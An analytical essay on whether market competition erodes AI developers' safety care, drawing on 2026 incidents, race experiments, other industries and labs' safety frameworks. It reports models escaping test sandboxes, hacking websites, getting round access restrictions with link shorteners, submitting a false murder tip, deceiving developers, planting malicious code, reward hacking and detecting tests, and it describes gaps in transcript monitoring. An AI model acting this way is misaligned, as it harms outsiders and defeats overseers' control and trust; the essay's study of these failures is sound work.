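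Broader monitoring takes more computing power. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found three such incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose quickly and had AI agents search the transcripts, but the search overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an outside evaluation group. The overlooked runs contained a fourth incident, from January.

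The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed only those, which kept the cost down, and found no further case as severe. But customers would not have noticed whether the company ran the scan, and the fault cost Anthropic no sales during the seven months it sat in the records.

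Commercial and public interests overlap more in alignment research. Models like Claude learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt practice tasks and receive rewards for success. If a task has a loophole, the model can learn to cheat. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing practice tasks faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for loopholes, misconfiguration or other defects.

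To learn what such tasks do to a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 real but flawed tasks. In simulations the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, and it was willing to give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before that training, and several models already on sale, misbehaved less. People who pay for working software don't want a model that cheats on its assignments, so clearing out bad tasks serves them as well as the public, and the month's freeze was less of a sacrifice than it looks.

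The same overhaul fixed a problem that customers would have been much less likely to notice. Some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is really reasoning about. Such a model might please customers just as much, but the people monitoring it would lose one of their best sources of information. Anthropic had already paused work for other reasons when it fixed this fault, so it is harder to say whether a company would accept a month's delay for the hidden fault alone.

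Tests for dangerous abilities conflict most directly with release schedules, because many of them must take place between the end of training and the release. The tests themselves take time, and a worrying result leads to more work and further delay. The tests also create risks. Testers switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do at its worst, and in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, a misconfigured test environment then gave the models access to the open internet.

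After those incidents, Anthropic asked its testing partners to take considerably more precautions. Before each test, they should check that the environment is sealed, have the model itself try to escape under close supervision, and make sure the task is solvable, since agents given an impossible task tend to look for a way around it. They should also watch each run live and stop it if the model goes beyond its task. This work takes skilled people's time and mainly benefits the owners of systems that a stray model might otherwise enter. But hacking tests also have a commercial benefit, because a high score can attract security companies as well as warn the public.

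A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model without paying for its development or keeping its safeguards. A developer therefore has strong selfish reasons to guard them. From early April 2026, Anthropic put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary. It redirected roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, moved some researchers off training, and paused most new product features. Teams could return to their old work only after they met strict criteria, and most had done so by early summer.

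This was a large burden for a company in a close race, and it counts against any theory that developers never slow down for safety. It also protected the company's most valuable property. Anthropic wrote that "What this work missed was evaluations". Automated review generally covered only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. As Dafoe's residual would predict, the effort went furthest where a failure would have hurt Anthropic and left a gap where the people harmed turned out to be outsiders. But one company's omission is weak evidence for a general rule, and Anthropic had also been expanding its monitoring of internal agents, which protects outsiders too.

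Leading developers also protect their lead by trying to stop distillation, in which rivals train models on the leader's answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from early evidence, that new methods have cut the data such rivals harvest by around 90 to 99 percent. The first reason it gives for these defences is safety, since companies have released copied models without comparably strong safeguards, and people could use them for serious harm. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic would have wanted the defences even if every copy were safe. Work like this therefore doesn't show that competition leaves other safety measures unharmed.

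### What the developers spend

The most recent spending figure comes from a September analysis by Anthropic, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. AI-led research and development took about 12% in the same week.

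The six percent figure is hard to interpret because it covers only one week, after most teams had finished the spring security push and before the July disclosures set off another round of safety work. Anthropic has since moved more of its researchers to alignment. The figure also depends on what the company counts as safety work, and a task like removing loopholes from training could be counted either way. Computing power is a poor measure of precautions that mainly cause delay or take up staff time. Freezing new practice tasks for a month, or having 150 engineers tighten access rules, might use very little of it.

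Staff figures are no more helpful. Anthropic said how many engineers it redirected but not how many it employs, so the share can't be calculated. The figure also can't be compared with the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that 30 percent of a laboratory's research scientists should work on safety, because the redirected staff were product engineers on a temporary assignment, not research scientists.

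Frontier laboratories disclose so little about their internal work that Anthropic presented its own figures as a model for what laboratories might publish. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI does itself, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a laboratory divides its computing power. Anthropic also says it would expect its numbers to change if developers coordinated on pacing. This suggests that its present allocation of effort depends partly on the absence of a common rule, although the remark covers all three measurements and doesn't say how much they would change or in which direction.

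A published share needs checking, since an earlier and much larger one was reportedly never delivered. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team for aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved it. People familiar with the team told Fortune in 2024 that it had never received the promised share. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the team's share of its total computing power would have shrunk, because the pledge covered only the 2023 supply and OpenAI kept buying chips.

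One outside attempt to judge companies' effort, the summer 2025 safety index in Grey and Segerie, assessed how prepared they were for extreme risks from future AI, including their stated strategies and their research on alignment and control. Anthropic came first with a D, Google DeepMind got a D−, and the other five companies failed. The index is more than a year old, and its grades don't show how much companies spent. But the low marks are for work that customers have the least reason to reward.

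### A false tip in Philadelphia

On the evening of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page for submitting tips on an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, falsely claiming to know something about the case, and submitted it.

Anthropic took ten weeks to notice that one of its AI models had submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The company found the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the "two-month delay" unacceptable; they were told 81 days after the tip was submitted. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and said that it had never reached homicide investigators. The safeguard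 that worked was therefore a spam filter on a website Anthropic did not run, and officials did not explain why it had caught the message.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, groups the case with three other kinds of behaviour. Its models had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of a browsing tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company called most of it "persistence", meaning that a model that can't complete its task works around an obstacle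 instead of stopping.

It is hard to tell how common this is. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report does not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed, or how often the behaviour occurred. "Minimal" is therefore Anthropic's own assessment of the cases it found.

Two gaps let the tip through. The model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and entering personal data, among other things, but not submitting forms. No monitor stopped the submission or flagged it at the time. The review that eventually found most of the cases began in July with cybersecurity tests, where the company expected the worst incidents, and only later reached more ordinary runs. Searching for severe cases first is sensible when there are hundreds of millions of transcripts, but it also means that a small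 model doing a routine task could bother a police department for weeks before anyone checked.

A competitive market would be expected to neglect monitoring in cases like this one. The people at risk were detectives and a grieving family, who need not have been customers, and no buyer of Claude could have known whether Anthropic was monitoring such runs.

But nothing Anthropic has published shows that competition caused the gap. None of it describes a manager who turned down better monitoring to meet a release date, or a rival's launch that cut a review short. The closest thing to evidence is the company's August admission that it was producing practice tasks faster than it could vet them. That shows safety work falling behind in the same year, but in a different part of the company, and Anthropic does not say why it was hurrying. A simple mistake would explain the tip equally well. Somebody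 wrote a list of forbidden actions and left one out, and organisations without competitors make such mistakes too.

Anthropic's response also doesn't fit a simple story about competition. It published the cases and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring tools reliably catch such behaviour. Customers buy agents to use on real websites, and testing without the internet makes it harder to learn how they will perform there, so the company accepted a commercial disadvantage. It did so once the problem was known and the police were about to make it public. To show that competition had caused the gap in monitoring, an investigator would need internal records from before July showing who had asked for wider monitoring, what it would have cost, and what the company did with the people and chips instead.

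## What evidence is there that competition makes AI developers less careful?

Researchers can seldom tell from a single incident, such as the false Philadelphia tip, whether competition was to blame, so they have looked for its effects elsewhere. Some have paid people to play simplified AI races, and others have watched professionals play the roles of companies and governments. Economists have measured how competition affected safety in older industries, where harm is common enough to count. The AI companies' own record covers the people and products in question, but it seldom includes the reasons for their decisions.

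### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online to play an AI race in pairs, and 340 finished. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later one, so players could expect about nine rounds. Whoever had gone further at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

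Unsafe development also earned 1.4 points more per round than Safe development, whatever the rival did. But it risked a setback, which wiped out a player's earnings from the race. Only a player who won or tied could suffer one. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. With a 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe in three rounds out of nine ran a 20% risk.

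Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions before collecting the data. They expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a player's general taste for risk to predict Unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choices in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices in the race.

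The rules may explain the first failure. Against a rival who always chose Safe, one Unsafe step was enough to win. In a nine-round race, that step carried a risk of about 7% in the 60% version and 10% in the 90% version, a small difference when the prize is 100 points.

After seeing these results, the researchers added the version with a 10% maximum, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but disappears in regressions that account for the players' backgrounds and the course of the race. The versions also ran at different times and drew different people. South Africans made up 69% of the players analysed in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version.

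### What players did when a rival turned Unsafe

The findings that gave the paper its title come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after their predictions had failed. Such analyses are useful for suggesting ideas, but analysing the data in enough different ways will usually produce some pattern. The main regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 players, from the second round onwards. The table compares two of these regressions with the researchers' preregistered statistical model. A positive number means that players became more likely to choose Unsafe, and an asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

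| Predictor of an Unsafe choice | Simple regression | Regression with interactions | Preregistered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.83* | 0.61* | 0.28 |
| Player chose Unsafe in the last round | 0.01 | −0.19 | −0.62* |
| Player is one step further ahead | 0.07 | −0.30* | −0.29 |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.21 | 0.22 | Not included |

The coefficients are changes in log-odds. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, a coefficient of 0.61 raises the probability to about 65%, and 0.28 raises it to about 57%. The response to a rival's behaviour has the same sign in every model, so it is the most believable of the exploratory results. But it is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance in the preregistered model, which accounts for some pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe than others.

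The evidence for an effect of falling behind is much weaker, and it doesn't support the claim that falling behind drives unsafe development. In the regression with interactions, the −0.30 coefficient applies only when both players had just chosen Safe, and it is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). It is not significant when the regression leaves out the players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice the sign reverses, so players who were further ahead were, if anything, a little more likely to choose Unsafe again.

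The rules also gave players who were behind a reason other than fear to choose Unsafe. Losers could not suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could collect the extra 1.4 points per round at no risk. A company in third place still faces risk, because its model can break into somebody's computers.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built a simulation in which players copy whichever strategies earn most. When success strongly influences copying, the best strategy at a maximum risk of 10% is always to choose Unsafe. At 60% it is to open with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it is to open with Safe and then copy the rival. The simulation adds only modest support for the idea that one side's haste could spread through such copying, because it matched the real players best when success had very little influence and chance had a lot.

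### A private setback and a shared catastrophe

In the experiment, a setback hit only the player who had taken the risk, so a player who always chose Safe was fully protected, even from a reckless rival. In the earlier two-company table, a disaster hit both companies, so being careful did not give a company the same protection. Real developers facing a shared catastrophe therefore benefit less from caution than the players in the experiment did, which would tend to make them race harder.

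Other differences work in the opposite direction. An Unsafe choice in the experiment could not injure a third person, so concern about harming others gave players no reason to avoid it, but such concern might restrain the head of an AI company. Shared danger also gives rivals a common interest in restraint, as in the stag hunt. The experiment can't show which of these effects is larger.

The experiment also can't show the effect of competition, because every player had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that they varied the risk and kept the contest the same. They had no comparison group of players developing the same technology for the same prize without a rival. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a competitor's moves once they are in a race, but provides no baseline for the 56%.

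### Professionals playing companies

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes a game called *Intelligence Rising*. Most of its players knew a good deal about AI, whereas players recruited online for a few pounds may know nothing about it. Teams act as the US and Chinese governments and as technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, they divide up their research effort and choose up to two other actions, some of them secret. A team that gets far enough can deploy AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did, and a dice roll then usually determines whether that AI is safe.

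The researchers ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. At least 39 included people working in, or training for, AI development or governance, and four games were for AI companies. Company teams often lectured governments about safety while putting most of their own research into capability, then rushed to do the missing safety work at the end. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, somebody usually broke it.

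No team in any of the 43 games delayed deploying its most advanced system because of imminent safety concerns. The facilitator explicitly offered the option to delay in almost every game, and many players knew the dangers well, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their decisions.

The game's rules may better explain why teams didn't wait. The game has victory conditions and a last turn, so a team that waits at the end gives up its win, and players suffer no real harm if the imaginary world is destroyed. Players did sometimes stop earlier, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that pausing before developing the most advanced AI often led to better outcomes. The facilitators also designed the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper from their own recollections, with completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge these limits. Like the experiment, the game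 has no version without a race for comparison, because they designed it to resemble one.

### Shorter tests and late reports in 2025

*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, a Financial Times article of April 2025, cited eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing who said that staff and outside groups now had days, rather than months, to look for dangerous abilities in new models. Testers reportedly had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which came out in April 2025. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work.

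Most of this evidence is testimony from insiders, and those who complain to a newspaper may not be typical. OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. It said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR wrote on the record that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time, which supports part of the story.

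Outsiders can check when AI companies published their safety reports, often called system cards or model cards. Several important releases in 2025 came before their reports.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | No separate report | |
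| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August | 42 days |

A late report does not necessarily mean that testing was late, since a company may finish its tests, release the model and write up the results afterwards. Google called its March release experimental, and OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a system card because it was not a frontier model. But for those weeks the public was using systems whose safety tests outsiders could not examine, and outsiders had no chance to object before the release.

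The Financial Times' sources blamed competition, but they were interpreting decisions that other people made. A public post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is better evidence. In January 2025, after DeepSeek had released its reasoning model, Altman welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". His post directly links a rival's launch to OpenAI's earlier release dates, but it doesn't establish that anyone cut a test to meet them. OpenAI's written safety rules, revised that April, also allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

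Reporting has since improved in at least one case. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November, the same day that EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) gives for the launch. Competition had hardly eased by then, so a more likely reason is that, since the start of 2026, California has required developers to publish such reports by the time they release a new frontier model. The report's date also doesn't show how long the testers had.

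### The model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI held back a system because of its safety tests, which no team in the simulation games had done. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The timing was awkward, since the company's annual developer conference was the next day (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). OpenAI had also paused the training of its most advanced models the week before the announcement, according to Beaumont's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

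Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports her explanation that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its assignment without checking back for directions. Jain was speaking for OpenAI, which had an interest in appearing strict, but her explanation was also unflattering because it told customers that the company's newest model misled people.

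It is harder to establish why OpenAI acted on those results, and concern about harm is only one of several plausible motives. Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the decision followed weeks of fierce criticism over OpenAI models that had escaped their test environments and hacked commercial and government websites. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day, and technology companies faced new pressure to answer for how people could abuse their models. A company in that position might hold back a flawed model to avoid another scandal.

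Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected some people to call the announcement a stunt to excite investors. He doubted it, because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. He also saw a commercial cost, since some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Such promises are easy to make, but under the theory of competitive pressure, a cautious company should expect to lose customers this way.

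Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was easier for OpenAI than it looks, because customers would have noticed the model's faults and the company already had new products to sell. Businesses don't want an agent that misleads them or exceeds their instructions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, describes the company as releasing models at "breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Astra early in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the week before the cancellation.

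The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model for later versions, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after the announcement. If that model replaced GPT-6.1, customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks beyond the planned date, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have launched. That wait was still a sacrifice, and it was similar in length to Anthropic's six-week training delay.

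The case disproves the claim that a company in a close race will never hold back a nearly finished model. It is only weak evidence against the more moderate claim that companies hold models back less often because of competition. To test that, outsiders would also need to know which models came close to failing and went on sale anyway. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. Jackson reports that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It invented identities to deceive developers and put malicious code into open-source projects. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real.

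Jackson reports that after OpenAI's agents got into Australian government medical data, the company apparently told officials nothing for weeks. So within about a month, under the same competitive pressure, OpenAI looked careful in shelving a model and careless in handling a data breach. Public attention may explain the difference as well as anything, since journalists were waiting for the model's launch date and the breach had no comparable date.

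### Emissions tests and airlines

Older industries can provide thousands of comparable decisions with measured results, which AI companies can't yet do. In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet limits on exhaust fumes. Drivers want to pass, and the people who breathe the fumes have no say in which garage a driver picks. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 garages in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed.

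The study compares existing garages and did not assign rivals to them at random, so areas with many garages could differ in other ways. But garages lost customers they had failed, which is evidence that being strict sends business to competitors. AI developers are in a similar position whenever customers prefer a model that refuses less.

Evidence from airlines is more about profitability than competition. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents and incidents, especially among the smaller airlines. This fits the idea that companies short of money spend less on maintenance or training, but there could be other causes, such as poor management that both lowers profits and leads to accidents.

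The history of the airline industry partly separates the effects of competition from those of financial strain. After the United States deregulated fares and routes in 1978, airlines competed much harder, but accident rates kept falling. The lesson for AI is limited because safety regulation stayed in place. The airline case shows that safety can improve under hard competition where a regulator inspects the planes and customers are afraid of crashing. An AI company with plenty of money might also feel less strain than a struggling one with the same rivals.

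### When competition saved lives

English hospitals are an unusually good comparison because the government introduced competition twice, under different rules. In the 1990s health authorities bought care from hospitals and could bargain over price. They could see waiting times but mostly couldn't see death rates. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008), in *Competition and Quality*, found that hospitals with more competitors had higher death rates among heart attack patients, although waiting times fell. They attribute this to hospitals improving what buyers could see and letting the rest get worse.

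From 2006, NHS patients in England could choose their hospital, and the government fixed the price of each treatment, so a hospital could attract patients only by being better or more convenient. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals before and after the change. Deaths from heart attacks fell further where patients had more hospitals to choose from, without higher spending. Where the market was 10% less concentrated, on a standard index, the death rate from heart attacks was about 3% lower.

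These studies are also observational. Heart attack patients rarely choose where the ambulance takes them, so the researchers use their deaths as an indicator of a hospital's general quality. Even so, the reversal within one health service is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that competition harms safety. What hospitals competed on appears to have mattered more than how many competitors they had.

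Publicly visible measures of quality can still mislead. In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose by about 5% and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. The finding became a standard example of reputation improving safety. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) later traced the apparent fall in illness to a salmonella outbreak that had raised the numbers across Southern California before grading began, and found no convincing evidence that the grades had made people healthier.

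The restaurants had an incentive to raise their scores, and the scores rose. An AI company competing on a published safety score would have the same incentive, and its models could get better at the test without getting safer. This danger is greater with AI than with restaurants because some models can detect when they are being tested, as GPT-6 Astra often seemed to do.

In these industries, the theory that competition makes firms less careful holds up reasonably well where customers want laxity or can't see quality, and poorly where they can see quality and care about it. These industries provide little evidence about rare catastrophes. Researchers could compare garages and hospitals because failed car tests and patient deaths happen every day, but they can't make the same comparison in an industry that has never had a global disaster.

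### The company without rivals

Nobody can directly measure how competition affects OpenAI's care, because that would require observing the company in the same year and with the same technology, both with and without rivals. The nearest substitute is to compare OpenAI at different times. Testers reportedly had six months with GPT-4, when the company was well ahead, and some had less than a week with o3, when several rivals were close. The theory predicts shorter testing under competition, but much else had changed in two years. OpenAI had automated some of its tests, had more experience of what to look for, and was releasing models more often, each a smaller step from the last.

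Improvements in AI models make it hard to isolate the effect of competition on testing. Better models attract investment and new competitors, and they also take more work to test because they can do more. A company could therefore fall behind on testing while its rivals catch up, even if competition wasn't the cause. Comparing developers that have many rivals with developers that have few doesn't solve this, because the leading developers all compete with one another.

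A developer with no competitors might be either more or less careful than one with rivals. It could spend six months on every test because it wouldn't have to respond to rivals' launches. But worried customers and employees would have no competitor to leave for, and there would be no other developer's safety practices to compare with its own.

A sudden launch by a rival, such as DeepSeek's in January 2025, is probably the best opportunity for a fairer test. If developers that sell similar products cut their planned safety testing short soon after such a launch, while developers less exposed to it did not, competition would be the likely cause. A researcher would need each company's planned testing dates, recorded before anyone knew that the rival's model was coming, and the actual dates to compare them with.

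## How can a company shield safety decisions from its own commercial deadlines?

A frontier developer often picks a launch date before it has its safety results. Sales staff then make promises to customers, and engineers plan their next project around the date. When a tester reports a problem, managers can easily see what each week of delay will cost but have a much vaguer idea of the harm the delay might prevent.

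In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week before the model's launch that May. One person told the Post that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

### From the test to the launch

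OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set out who decides on a release. A deadline can interfere at every step of that decision.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | What a deadline can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff measure dangerous abilities | Staff measure dangerous abilities and look for misalignment | Testers skip slow tests or have no time to repeat them |
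| Reading the results | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Internal experts, who draft a risk report, and colleagues who comment on it | Readers get the results too late to question them |
| Saying no | Company leadership, which can reject the group's advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The people deciding also have to answer for revenue |
| Overruling | The board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the decisions | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which usually hear after the approval | Stopping the launch has become expensive and embarrassing |

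The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people without a financial stake in Anthropic who help choose its directors.

Repeat tests are probably the easiest to skip under a deadline. Suppose a launch is six weeks away and testing whether the model can help someone build bioweapons takes four. If the tests reveal a problem that takes engineers two weeks to fix, the launch date arrives before anyone has tested the repaired model. Repeating the full tests would delay the launch by four weeks, and managers whose rivals are a few months behind will be tempted to accept a quick check instead.

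A board also has to know about a launch in advance to stop it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

### Staff, money and the burden of proof

In their 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several ways to give caution more weight inside a company. The least formal is a safety culture, in which staff look for dangers without waiting for instructions and managers expect to hear bad news. It helps most with problems that no rule anticipated, such as the false Philadelphia tip, which got through because no rule banned submitting forms. But any company can claim to have a safety culture, and staff who see managers ignore a few warnings will stop giving them.

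Internal auditors check whether a company follows its own procedures. They should report to the board, so that the manager of a launch has no control over their pay or promotion. A chief risk officer has a wider job. Hendrycks and colleagues want this officer to review decisions to train or deploy a model, so that the chief executive doesn't make them alone. An officer who can refuse approval is much better able to resist a deadline than one who can only advise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and chief executive approve releases together, but the company's policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between them.

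With a fixed share of resources, such as the 30 percent of research scientists that the overview suggests, safety teams don't have to defend their budget whenever a launch approaches. The company still has to provide that share, which OpenAI reportedly failed to do with the computing power it pledged in 2023. Its newer monitoring may be harder to underfund because the monitors run alongside the models, so their budget should grow as the models do more work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing at about 20%.

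The overview also recommends that companies show a system is safe before deploying it, rather than deploy it unless someone shows it is dangerous. The space shuttle Challenger is the usual example of why this matters. NASA had a launch schedule to meet but no commercial rival. On the evening before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch in the forecast cold. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that they had been expected to prove the launch unsafe, when the usual practice was to prove it safe.

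OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, extends this duty to an earlier stage, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models improve. Under such a duty, a company with incomplete evidence on launch day has to wait, whereas under the opposite rule it may go ahead. The protection is lost if the safety case's reviewer is under the same deadline as its writer and accepts a weak case.

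### Rules written before the launch

A frontier safety framework is a company's published set of rules for which safeguards each dangerous ability requires. The company names an ability that would make a model much more dangerous, tests for it, specifies the safeguards such a model needs, and halts if those safeguards aren't ready. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development, along with internal and external oversight, among the features these policies share.

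One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A model that can do this needs filters that are hard to get around and protection against opportunistic theft of its weights. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" ability, and also during development for a model with "Critical" ability, even if it never plans to release that model.

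Writing the rules early lets managers choose a standard when no particular launch is at stake, but they can still revise it later. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for ASL-3, its next level of protection, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. Eight days later the company launched Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3. Anthropic's reason was that the bioweapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and much less from a theft by one of a few employees. That may well be right, but it would have been more convincing six months earlier, because outsiders can't tell whether a change made a week before a launch corrects the standard or weakens it to meet the deadline.

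The Astra model put OpenAI's safety framework under more strain. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, and began rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level and that it would soon release the model broadly. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

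The pause counts in the framework's favour because the company halted valuable work close to a threshold it had set 16 months earlier. Restricting the dangerous abilities is also a safeguard. However, OpenAI was rewriting its rules while preparing to release the model that had exposed their weaknesses, and its leaders had the final say on how much protection was enough.

### When a rival goes ahead

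A company that follows its own safety framework can still face a competitor that has none. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

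Google DeepMind made its conditions broader and vaguer in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's early policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this policy paired each level of ability with the protections needed to keep risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer commits to doing the latter alone. The remaining promise to pause is more conditional than the original because it depends on Anthropic's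 rivals.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
| All close rivals have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A rival adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to catch up, without necessarily delaying |
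| A close rival is careless | No promise to delay, though Anthropic might still do so |

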